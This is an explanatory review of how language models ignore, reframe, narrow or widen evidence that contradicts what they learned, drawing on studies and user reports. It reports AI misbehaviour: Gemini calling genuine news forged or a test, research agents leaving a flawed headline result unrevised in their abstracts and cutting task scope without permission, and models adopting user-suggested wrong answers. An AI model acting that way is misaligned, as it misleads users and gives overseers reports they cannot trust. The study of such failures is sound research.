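# Detecting whether trained models reinterpret or ignore contradictory inputs rather than updating

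## What it means for a model to update, and to fail to

When a trained AI model receives an input that contradicts what it learned, it may change its conclusion, ignore the input, or explain it away. Researchers have built a range of methods for telling these responses apart. This work matters because people give models documents, search results and logs and expect the output to reflect them. Telling the responses apart is difficult because a model can repeat a new fact correctly and still work from the old one. Most of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chat assistants and AI agents, which take in and produce text. Some of it concerns models that also take in images.

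### Two sources of an answer

A language model's answer can draw on two sources: its stored knowledge and its context. Stored knowledge, which papers usually call parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training. It is held in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The context is everything the model receives at the time of use: the user's prompt, documents, images, tool results, and its own earlier text.

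In January 2026 Equatorial Guinea announced that its capital would move from Malabo, on an island, to Ciudad de la Paz, on the mainland. A travel assistant whose model finished training before the announcement would answer Malabo if asked for the country's capital. If a user then pastes in an official notice that the move has taken place and asks for help arranging a visit to the foreign ministry, the notice is a contradictory input because, taken at face value, it conflicts with the model's stored knowledge.

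Outdated training data is the most common cause of such a conflict. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, call it context–memory conflict and note that prompts often include information newer than the model's training cutoff. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes static facts, which have one answer, temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. A capital is a temporal fact, though it rarely changes. Training data can also be right in general but wrong about the case at hand, as when a particular ministry is outside the capital, where ministries usually are. Sometimes the document is unreliable instead, and if the notice is a forgery or a page from a novel, Malabo was the right answer.

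To study a conflict, researchers first need to know what the model had stored. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on outdated code, defines stored knowledge as the answer a model gives without context, and then supplies a context that contradicts that answer. Sun and colleagues are stricter, counting an answer as stored only if the model gives it across several phrasings and rejects the alternatives, because a model asked a bare yes-or-no question may simply agree with whatever the questioner asserts.

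Sun and colleagues found that even when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from a supplied passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower on implausible passages that contradicted its stored knowledge than on passages that agreed with it. Artificial tests of this kind probably exaggerate how often the problem comes up, because outright conflicts were rare in the real retrieved documents that Augenstein's group examined. The same group found that manipulated text changed models' answers about fixed facts more easily than their answers about facts that change regularly. This is a problem for the travel assistant, because the models updated least where new information is most likely to be true.

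### What a language model computes

The software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The software picks a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the answer grows one token at a time.

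Between input and output, each token has a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which read from one token's stream and write to another's. Which token a head reads from is separate from what it copies, so either can go wrong without the other. The rest come from an ordinary neural network that works on each token by itself.

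The values in these vectors during a particular run are the model's activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. When researchers look inside a model, they usually read or alter its activations.

Suppose the assistant has the notice in its context and has just written "The capital of Equatorial Guinea is". The next word depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer, so information can affect the answer only if it reaches that vector. Attention heads can carry "Ciudad de la Paz" there from the notice, but the weights can still supply "Malabo", as they did before the notice arrived. The two contributions are added together, and the answer depends on their relative strength.

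Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the context that can shape everything they write afterwards. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers gave file-handling agents two versions of a work history, which differed in whether a certain file was locked, and then swapped the reasoning the model had written for each. The swap changed which files the agent moved, and it had a larger effect than the history itself. Written reasoning can also lead a model to reject a new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes cases in which a model trained on implausible new facts, like Swedish being the official language of Japan, used the new fact correctly when it answered without written reasoning. When it reasoned first, it recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went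 back to what it had learned earlier.

### Answer, use and representation

After the assistant receives the notice, its answer, its use of the notice and its internal representation can differ in whether they reflect the change. The answer is what the assistant states when asked for the capital. Its use of the notice shows in choices that depend on the fact without stating it, such as which airport and hotel to suggest. The representation is what its activations encode as it produces the response. For example, the assistant might answer "Ciudad de la Paz" and cite the notice correctly, then propose a flight to the island and two nights in Malabo.

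Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found almost exactly this split in facts learned through fine-tuning (a little further training) rather than from a document. Shi fine-tuned small open models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions one step removed, such as who is head of state of that person's country. The original models, working from their own knowledge, got slightly more than half of such questions right.

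In the activations, the vector at the phrase that stands for the person's country was no closer to the model's usual representation of the new country after the extra training than before it. When Shi copied that usual representation into place and changed nothing else, accuracy in one model rose from between 21 and 28% to about 55%. The second step of the inference already worked but lacked the right input. Most of these models had seven or eight billion weights, and they answered without written reasoning. A larger model that first writes down the new country's name may well do better.

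Conversely, a model can answer with an old value while its activations contain the new one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models dialogues in which a user revises a preference, such as a learning style, and asked for the latest one. When the models wrongly returned an old value, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) still gave the current value a mean probability of 84.8% in a Qwen model and 82.2% in a Llama model, compared with 3 to 7% when the labels were shuffled. Both values were in the context, so this was not a conflict with stored knowledge. However, a probe's ability to read a value does not show that the model uses it. Larger models also fail when the history is complicated. On logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state for 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18, though both answered all 40 correctly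 from a snapshot of the final state.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert if it can be decoded but plays no such role. They gave models random walks through a hidden grid in which each position was named with an arbitrary word. The activations came to mirror the grid, but open models did badly when they had to apply a simple rule about positions in it. These models did much better when the prompt described the layout explicitly. Leading models that reason in writing sometimes succeeded at the task.

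### Updating and immunised responses

A model updates when an input changes what it concludes, both in its answer and in whatever depends on that answer. Suppose an assistant reads a notice that Equatorial Guinea's capital has moved from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz. If it names the new capital but books a hotel in Malabo for a trip to the capital, it has at best partly updated. If it names Ciudad de la Paz because its training data already covered the move, it has not updated, since the notice made no difference. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses a looser notion, in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer in light of new information in the context. That is easier to measure, but it would count the assistant that booked the Malabo hotel as having updated.

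A response is immunised when the model keeps its old belief even though the input warranted a change. The assistant might ignore the notice, call it a forgery or an exercise, accept it for only one reply, or broaden the meaning of "capital" so that Malabo still qualifies.

The condition about warrant matters because a model that keeps to Malabo when the notice is a crude fake is behaving correctly. Shapira and colleagues judge warrant by the support available at the time, not by how things turn out, because credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and a baseless claim is sometimes true. A convincing notice that later proves to be a hoax still warranted an update when it arrived. The size of the warranted update depends on how probable the old belief was beforehand and how reliable the source is, and Bayesian probability theory can make this relationship exact.

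### "Belief" as a working term

In this field, "belief" is best taken as a working term for stable dispositions to say and do certain things, together with the representations that support them. Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are, and argues that a bare language model does not know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means by which a model reaches it. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, yet people still track the truth some of the time.

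Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* treats believing something as having the right pattern of dispositions: to act on it, to draw inferences from it, and to have certain conscious experiences. Because the pattern includes conscious experiences, he leaves open whether AI systems have beliefs, and he uses "belief*" for the rest of the pattern. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. On a dispositional view, the travel assistant is somewhere between believing and not believing in the new capital. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes the same problem in people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. He treats them as in-between cases of believing.

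Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. They set four requirements for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to decide what to output.

Whether it is useful to describe models as having beliefs is partly an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to predict some of the responses from the others using a single hidden number, which they interpreted as a degree of belief. The method worked well for the most capable models, ranking their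 responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, but much less well for weak ones. However, a model's number is not fixed, even for a single case. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, differences between the pieces of reasoning they wrote accounted for about half the variation in their stated probabilities.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also treats a belief as whatever helps to predict behaviour, and argues that model beliefs are unstable and far more dependent on context than those of humans or animals. The two positions are compatible, because consistency across 16 prompts about one patient does not show what the model will do when given a new document.

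### What a correct answer leaves open

Before January 2026, an assistant that named Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea was right. It might have changed that answer after reading a notice that the capital had moved, or it might have kept it whatever documents it was shown. Ordinary questions about capitals could not have revealed which, because the difference shows only when the assistant is given contrary evidence.

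Recent models differ greatly on this point. Shapira and colleagues gave two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, factual questions along with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%. A high rate is not good in itself, because half of the suggestions were wrong, and Sonnet 5 also adopted 78% of suggestions backed only by the user's word, compared with 21% for Opus 5.

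## Ignoring, reframing, narrowing and widening

An immunised response can take four forms. In ignoring, the model carries on as if it had not received the contradictory input. In reframing, it reinterprets the input, for example as a forgery, a joke or a test, so that the input no longer contradicts the old belief. In narrowing, it accepts the input within a small context and keeps the old belief everywhere else. In widening, it broadens the old belief, or a concept in it, until it fits the contradictory case. Philosophers and psychologists described similar responses in people long before anyone looked for them in models.

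### Earlier accounts of protected beliefs

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper observed that a scientist can rescue any theory from a failed prediction by adding an auxiliary assumption, changing a definition, or calling the experimenter unreliable or even a liar. Popper called such moves conventionalist stratagems, and later adopted the word "immunisation" from the German philosopher Hans Albert. He accepted added assumptions only if they did not make the theory harder to test. A general suspicion of lying breaks that rule because it can be used to dismiss any observation.

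Imre Lakatos gave a more detailed account in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), an imagined classroom debate about Euler's theorem on polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The theorem states that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube fits, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One way to save the theorem is to deny that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Another is exception-barring, which admits the hollow cube as a polyhedron but restricts the theorem to a safer class, such as solids without dents or holes. A third, monster-adjustment, reinterprets a counterexample so that it fits the theorem. For instance, a star-shaped solid with 12 five-pointed faces gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6, but counting each star as five separate triangles gives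 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

Monster-barring and monster-adjustment are both reframing, because they change how one classifies or reads the awkward case. Exception-barring is close to narrowing, but a mathematician who openly restricts a theorem has changed a belief, whereas a model that narrows keeps the exception smaller than the evidence allows. Widening stretches a concept to defend a belief, while Lakatos's fourth term, concept-stretching, mostly describes critics extending "polyhedron" to strange solids to refute the theorem.

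In later work Lakatos described research programmes, each with a core that its members hold fixed and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when results go wrong. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science (2025)* explains that he counted a new version of a theory as progressive if it predicted a new and unexpected fact. On this view, a model that calls a document forged has adjusted its protective belt, and one can ask whether the forgery story predicts anything checkable.

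Clark Chinn and William Brewer (1993) listed seven ways that people, including science students, respond to anomalous data. A person can ignore the data, reject them, exclude them from the theory's domain, hold them in abeyance, reinterpret them, make a peripheral change to the theory, or change the theory itself. Ignoring is the same in both lists, and changing the theory is updating. Rejection and reinterpretation both count as reframing. Exclusion resembles narrowing, since the person does not dispute the data but denies that they bear on the theory. A peripheral change could be narrowing, if it adds an exception, or widening, if it loosens a concept. Abeyance matches none of the four forms, and probably should not, because a model that writes that it cannot yet reconcile a document with what it knows, and becomes less confident, has not protected its belief.

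Pseudoscience supplies more elaborate defences. Boudry and Braeckman (2011), in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, separate arguments that believers bring in from outside from defences that are part of the belief system itself. A chapter of the same title in Boudry's thesis *Here be Dragons* (2011) lists five types:

- Conspiracy thinking is reframing, because contrary evidence becomes the conspirators' own work.
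- Changing the rules of play is also reframing, though what changes is the standard of evidence.
- Invisible escape clauses are a kind of narrowing. A psychic might explain that the powers fail whenever a sceptic is in the room.
- Conceptual equivocations and moving targets are widening. The believer switches between a bold claim and a safe one that share a name.
- Postdiction and feedback loops come closest to widening as well, since explanations made up after the fact let almost any outcome count in the belief's favour.

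None of the five is ignoring, which needs no argument.

People who defend a belief usually have a reason to want to keep it, and it is unclear whether models have anything similar. *Disruption, self-presentation and defensive tactics at the threshold of learning* avoids this problem by defining defensiveness by what people visibly do and say. It describes three layers of tactics: avoiding a disruptive meaning, delegitimising it and limiting its impact. These roughly correspond to ignoring, reframing and narrowing, and a researcher can look for them in a model's output without settling whether the model has motives.

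### Ignoring

An agent can run an experiment that counts against its favoured explanation and still report that explanation. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built a test to detect this, using 60 simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The gene names are invented, so the agent can't rely on stored knowledge. It raises, lowers or blocks genes, observes how the organism's visible traits respond, and then names the fault. Because the researchers know how the genes are really wired, they can work out whether an experiment separates the true fault from a rival that fits the original symptoms.

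In the 43 organisms where such experiments were available, agents ran at least one in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. They typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing this evidence, so it did not come too late to use. In one session, the agent tested the gene G008 in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent still named G008 as the fault fourteen experiments later. The overall figures may exaggerate the problem, because a result can rule out one rival to the true fault without ruling out the one the agent eventually names.

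The researchers then gave seven models the records of real investigations to find the step at which they failed to use the evidence. When the record included two candidate causes and the result each predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right cause 88 to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, they did so only 51 to 74% of the time. The models could also revise a working hypothesis when the comparison was explicit. Much of the apparent ignoring therefore probably happens because models don't work out what their favoured explanation predicts. If an agent never derives the prediction, nothing in its reasoning shows that the result contradicts the explanation.

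Supplying the missing prediction is a useful check because a model that had merely failed to derive it should then change its answer, while a model that keeps its answer is ignoring the evidence in a stronger sense. To separate ignoring from reframing, a researcher can delete the contradictory input and run the model again. If the model was ignoring the input, the output should stay much the same. If it was reframing the input, the original output will usually contain some sign of this, such as a claim that the input was forged, which disappears when the input is deleted.

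Longer research projects show a similar pattern, though the categories are looser. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 800 runs in which agents took a scientific question from first idea to written report. An AI judge that read the code, logs and data as well as the reports found contradictory evidence left unaddressed in 60.8% of runs. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall, but the researchers did not publish its accuracy for each kind of failure. The 60.8% figure also includes runs in which the agent wrote about the contrary evidence but did nothing further, so it does not measure how often agents ignored such evidence.

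### Reframing, and the date according to Gemini 3

The best-known case of reframing concerns the date. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access and was trying the model. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to BusinessGhana, and it treated 2024 as the current year. When Karpathy told it the year was 2025, it responded that he was trying to trick it.

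Karpathy's own account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model. He gave it articles and images from what it took to be the future, and it insisted that all of them were fake. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". When he showed it Google Image Search results, it picked out tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With search on, the model looked up the news itself, wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for gaslighting him.

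All the evidence before that point came through Karpathy, so the model could explain it away with one auxiliary assumption, that he was fabricating it, and more articles from him would not have helped. If he had been, an independent search should not have turned up the same news. When it did, the model dropped the forgery explanation. The model had treated ordinary features of genuine pages as positive evidence of fraud, which goes beyond the doubt that a stranger's documents sometimes warrant.

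Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation). But users of the released model soon reported similar behaviour. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her text. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. The model's reasoning, which Google displays in lightly summarised form, treated that date as being in the future, questioned whether GPT-5 was real, and classed the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario". The model then returned the edits she had asked for without mentioning any of this.

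By February 2026, Gemini was treating search results the same way. When one user asked who leads the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had taken the news snippets for satire or an alternate reality because they were dated 2026. When asked about a recent White House broadcast, its reasoning described the search results as almost certainly simulated and suggested that they might be a test of how it handled hypothetical material. It then chose to answer as though the results were true. The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a lot of wasted reasoning.

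These later cases combine reframing with something close to narrowing, because the model treats the evidence as fiction and then answers correctly within that fiction. Anyone who checked only the answer would conclude that the model had updated. The difference may show when the model has to go beyond the supplied material. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking a Gemini coding tool to convert a website. The tool offered to add references about a war, and every link it supplied was dead. The tool's explanation was that it had thought 2026 was in the future, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause.

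The behavior predates Gemini 3. In *Time craziness from the past*, a forum post about a conversation in March 2025, a user reports sending Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone showing the date, which the model called "hypothetical". Another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, quotes reasoning that attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock on the user's machine. This explanation served the same purpose as forgery in Karpathy's case, but it is more plausible because computer clocks do go wrong.

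All of this evidence is anecdotal. People post their strangest conversations, often without the full prompt, and nobody in these accounts counted how often the model accepted the date without objecting. The episodes therefore show that reframing happens in ordinary use, but not how often. A controlled test would vary only the source of the information. Reframing that stems from distrust of the user should weaken when the same fact comes from an independent search, whereas a model that ignores the fact should ignore it whatever the source.

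### Narrowing

The date also provides the clearest measured example of narrowing. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year a model states with the year its grammar implies. The test measures the model's next-word probabilities after openings such as "In 1960 there", where "was" suggests that 1960 is past and "will" suggests that it is in the future. The implied current year is the first one for which the past tense is no longer more likely.

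They then told models in the system prompt what year it was, using each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small open model that they had trained to use such prompts stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its grammar matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time. The year its grammar implied always stayed between 2019 and 2030. When told it was 1988, for example, the model said 1988 but chose its verbs as if it were 2022. Greater size helped only sometimes. The largest Qwen model they tested, with 27 billion weights, and another with 9 billion both stated every year correctly, but the implied year was right in 53.3% of cases for the larger model and 1.1% for the smaller one.

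In a related model with seven billion weights, the researchers found a single direction in the activations that linked a year to its tense. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from another year, the verb's tense changed to match. They found no comparable pathway shared by all the ways of asking for the current year. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the implied one, but an edit aimed at one barely changed the other.

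This behaviour looks like narrowing, since the model uses the new date in direct answers but still chooses verb tenses to fit the old one. The model learned its tenses from the huge body of general text used early in training, and learned to state a year from the much smaller set of example conversations that came later. That probably explains the behaviour, rather than any defence of the old date. Most of the years in the prompts were false, so the experiment measures how widely the model applies an instruction, not whether it resists good evidence.

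A case from Fei and colleagues is closer to narrowing in the face of good evidence. An agent had to find out whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had barely trained and did little better than predicting the average every time. The agent noticed this and called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but only in the review section of its paper. It left the 22.4% in the opening of the abstract. The judge found that agents had identified a critical flaw and then reported the unrevised conclusion in 82.5% of the 800 runs.

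Research agents also narrow their tasks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had specified. They inspected 64 of the runs by hand. In 21, the agent had cut the scope without permission, by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or pursuing a narrower objective. Narrowing a task is a useful warning sign, but it is different from narrowing a belief. An agent that does less than it was told to, and says so, may still have drawn the right conclusion from what it did. It would be narrowing a belief if it found evidence against its method, dropped the conditions that produced that evidence, and still claimed that the method worked in general.

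In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the standard one when the agent held back a fifth of the data for testing, but did worse when the agent fitted it to the full dataset. The method also failed on all three new materials. The agent acknowledged these failures and made them the focus of its paper. Lee and colleagues fault it for not trying to improve the method when it had time to, but it did change its conclusion in response to the evidence.

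To detect narrowing, a researcher has to test the same fact in a setting that the input did not mention, and know whether the input should apply there. For example, a model that accepts a premise only for the duration of a short story is behaving correctly.

### Widening

Few cases of widening in language models have been documented. The nearest experiment is in *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), which turns a philosophers' pastime into a test. One copy of a model attacks a definition with a counterexample, another repairs the definition, and the process repeats. In one example, the first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun", and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. A widening reply would be that the player is having fun in some broader sense of the word.

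The models instead repaired their definitions mostly by adding special cases, although the instructions had ruled out merely listing exceptions. Over 50 rounds the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. Much of this resembles what Lakatos called exception-barring. But the experiment cannot show whether a model would stretch a concept to keep an answer it had already given, because the models had no earlier conclusion of their own and were told to revise. Many of the counterexamples were also bad. In a sample of 60, five human judges accepted 32% on average, which means that the models were often repairing definitions in response to invalid objections.

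Fei and colleagues report a behavior closer to widening. In 44.6% of their runs, the agent set a condition for disproving its hypothesis that could not be met. This protects a belief before the evidence arrives, whereas widening protects it afterwards.

For a clear but invented case, suppose an agent working on one of Gogleva's organisms has concluded that G008 is faulty. A new experiment shows that G008 works normally and that the fault lies in a gene that controls it. The agent replies that the result confirms its diagnosis, because "a fault in G008" includes any fault that acts through G008. The agent has accepted the experiment as genuine and relevant, so this is neither reframing nor narrowing. But the diagnosis now fits almost any fault in that part of the network, so it no longer identifies which gene to repair.

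The simplest test is to have the model write down in advance what its claim rules out, then compare that with its answer after it receives the evidence. A second test is to check whether the model applies the looser definition to a case where no earlier claim is at stake, such as another gene in the same position. If it returns to the strict definition, it probably stretched the concept only to save its answer. If it uses the looser definition consistently, it may simply have improved the concept. Boudry and Braeckman describe the same switching between definitions in skilled pseudoscientists, using the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's term "motte and bailey", which refers to a castle whose defenders retreat from open ground to a tower.

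### Signatures of the four forms

Each form of immunised response should differ from a full update in its own way, as the table below shows. The entries for activations are predictions, except the one for narrowing, which is based on findings by van Adrichem and colleagues.

| Form | Answer | Downstream use | Written reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | The old answer, much as it would be without the input | Follows the old belief | Leaves the input out, or mentions it and draws nothing from it | May contain the new information, but with little effect on the output |
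| Reframing | The old answer with an objection to the source, or the new answer given as part of a supposed scenario | Follows the new information inside the scenario and the old belief outside it | Calls the input fake, fictional, hypothetical or a test | Contain the new information together with signs that the model treats it as false or fictional |
| Narrowing | The new answer to a direct question | Follows the old belief in other tasks, wordings or parts of a document | Accepts the input but does not carry it over | Old and new information affect different outputs, and changing one leaves the other in place |
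| Widening | The old answer, with the input cited in support | Switches between a loose and a strict meaning of the same term | Changes a definition after the evidence arrives | Represent the input as true, while the representation of the concept shifts to include it |

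## When a model is right not to update

A model is sometimes right to reject an input. A detector that flagged every unchanged answer would therefore penalise good judgement and give a perfect score to a model that believed everything. To avoid this, researchers need a standard for how much an input should change a belief. Probability theory provides one for degrees of belief, and the logic of belief revision provides another for statements that a reasoner either accepts or does not.

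### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule specifies how a degree of belief should change when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. For an old belief H and new evidence E, the rule is:

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

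Here P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 1/10 cuts the odds of H to a tenth of what they were, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. A model is therefore right to keep its answer if the input was equally likely whether or not the answer was true, as with a message from someone who would make the same claim regardless of the facts.

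Suppose a model gives H, "it is 2024", a probability of 0.99, and a user then supplies three news articles dated 2026. If H is false, each article has a probability of 1. If H is true and nobody has staged anything, each has a probability of 0.1, which allows generously for misprints and fiction. Each article therefore divides the odds of H by 10, from 99 to 9.9, 0.99 and then 0.099, so the probability of H falls to 0.91, 0.50 and then 0.09.

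Now add an auxiliary assumption A, "the material is staged". Give A a probability of 0.01 if H is true, and assume that anyone who stages the material fakes all of it, so that A makes every article certain. If H is true, the probability of seeing n articles is then:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ

The second term shrinks with each article, but the 0.01 remains. For three articles the sum is about 0.011, eleven times what it would be without A, and belief in H is 0.52 instead of 0.09. However many articles follow, the odds cannot fall below 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, a probability of just under 0.50.

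| Articles seen | Belief in H, no staging possible | Belief in H, each article may be staged separately | Belief in H, one staging covers all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

If unconnected people might each have faked one article, with a probability of 0.01 each time, belief in H falls almost as fast as it would with no excuse. But once a shared excuse like A explains the first article, it explains the rest without another unlikely assumption. However many articles there are, together they cannot count against H more than a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/100.

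A curve that falls and then levels off is therefore a sign of reframing, though redundant evidence can also produce one. If ten newspapers reprint the same agency story, the later copies add little, and belief should level off even if the model doesn't suspect forgery. Asking the model about staging helps to separate the two cases. In the example, the probability of staging rises from about 0.01 to 0.08, 0.33 and 0.47 over the three articles, by which point it accounts for nearly all the remaining belief in 2024.

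### Reasonable and unreasonable excuses

The psychologist Samuel Gershman used the same reasoning to explain why people's beliefs survive contrary evidence. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, starts from a formula that the philosopher Michael Strevens published in 2001. It concerns a central belief h, an auxiliary assumption a, and data d that would be impossible if both were true:

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

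In the example, h is "it is 2024" and a is "the material is genuine", the opposite of A. If both probabilities are 0.99, the probability of h falls to 0.4975, the level at which the curve settles. If the model were more confident that the material was genuine, at 0.999, the probability of h would fall to 0.09. The contradiction counts more against the auxiliary assumption a when the central belief h is strongly held, and more against h when a is well supported.

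The formula assumes that the data are certain unless h and a are both true, so every remaining explanation must predict the data with certainty. Gershman argues that people's everyday theories often come close to this, because people favour a few explanations that leave little to chance. His argument may not apply to language models, but the general result does because it follows from the probabilities alone, so resistance to evidence is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning.

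Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory against anomalous observations by proposing an unseen planet. In the 1840s he did this to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. Both proposals fitted the data. On Gershman's account, "ad hoc" is just a label for an explanation that has a low prior probability but makes the evidence very likely, and the form of such an explanation doesn't show whether it is a good one.

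Whether reframing is a fault therefore depends on the prior probability the model in effect gave to staging, which a researcher can estimate from a levelling curve. The estimate is the odds at which belief settles divided by the starting odds. If belief starts at 0.99 and settles at 0.91, the estimate is roughly one in ten. Such a prior need not be absurd, because developers do test models with invented documents and false dates, but it would be hard to defend in an ordinary conversation about the news.

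A researcher could test such suspicions with a method from an old dispute in physics. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes that indicated charged particles, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants, doing similar experiments, did not. James Chadwick settled the matter by showing that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes just as often when no particles could have been present. A researcher could likewise show a model genuine pages that agree with its stored knowledge and ask it to look for signs of fabrication. If it finds as many as it did in the pages it doubted, those signs are not evidence of fabrication. If it finds them only in pages with unexpected dates, the dates are probably the only reason it sees them. A surprising date can justify some extra suspicion, but the model should not then count the supposed visual flaws as further evidence.

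The prior for H also needs checking. For a model whose training data end in 2024, 0.99 is far too high, because people use models for months or years after training. If the model gave "it is 2024" a probability of 0.2, a single article would reduce that to less than 0.03, even with the staging excuse available. The probability would stay below 0.05 even if staging were ten times as likely. Most of the error in such a case therefore comes from the prior rather than the excuse.

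Evidence that the excuse does not cover should still count in full. If the user could have staged the articles but not the results of an independent search, one search result would reduce belief in H from 0.52 to about 0.10. This fits the way Gemini 3 accepted the date once it had a search tool. A model can extend its excuse to cover the tool, but that is a larger assumption and should have started with a lower probability. If it started at 0.001, belief in H would settle near 0.09 as search results accumulated. Gershman describes a similar pattern in work on stereotypes by Renée Weber and Jennifer Crocker. People revised a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread over many individuals than when a few individuals had them all, perhaps because a few people are easy to dismiss as exceptions.

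Contrary evidence can strengthen a belief without violating Bayes' rule. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't, and each side became more convinced. Alan Jern and colleagues later showed that a rational reader who suspects researchers of bias can respond this way, because that reader also treats an unwelcome study as evidence of bias. So a model that becomes more confident after reading a contrary document may have reasoned coherently from a bad assumption about the source, and more documents from that source would do little to correct it.

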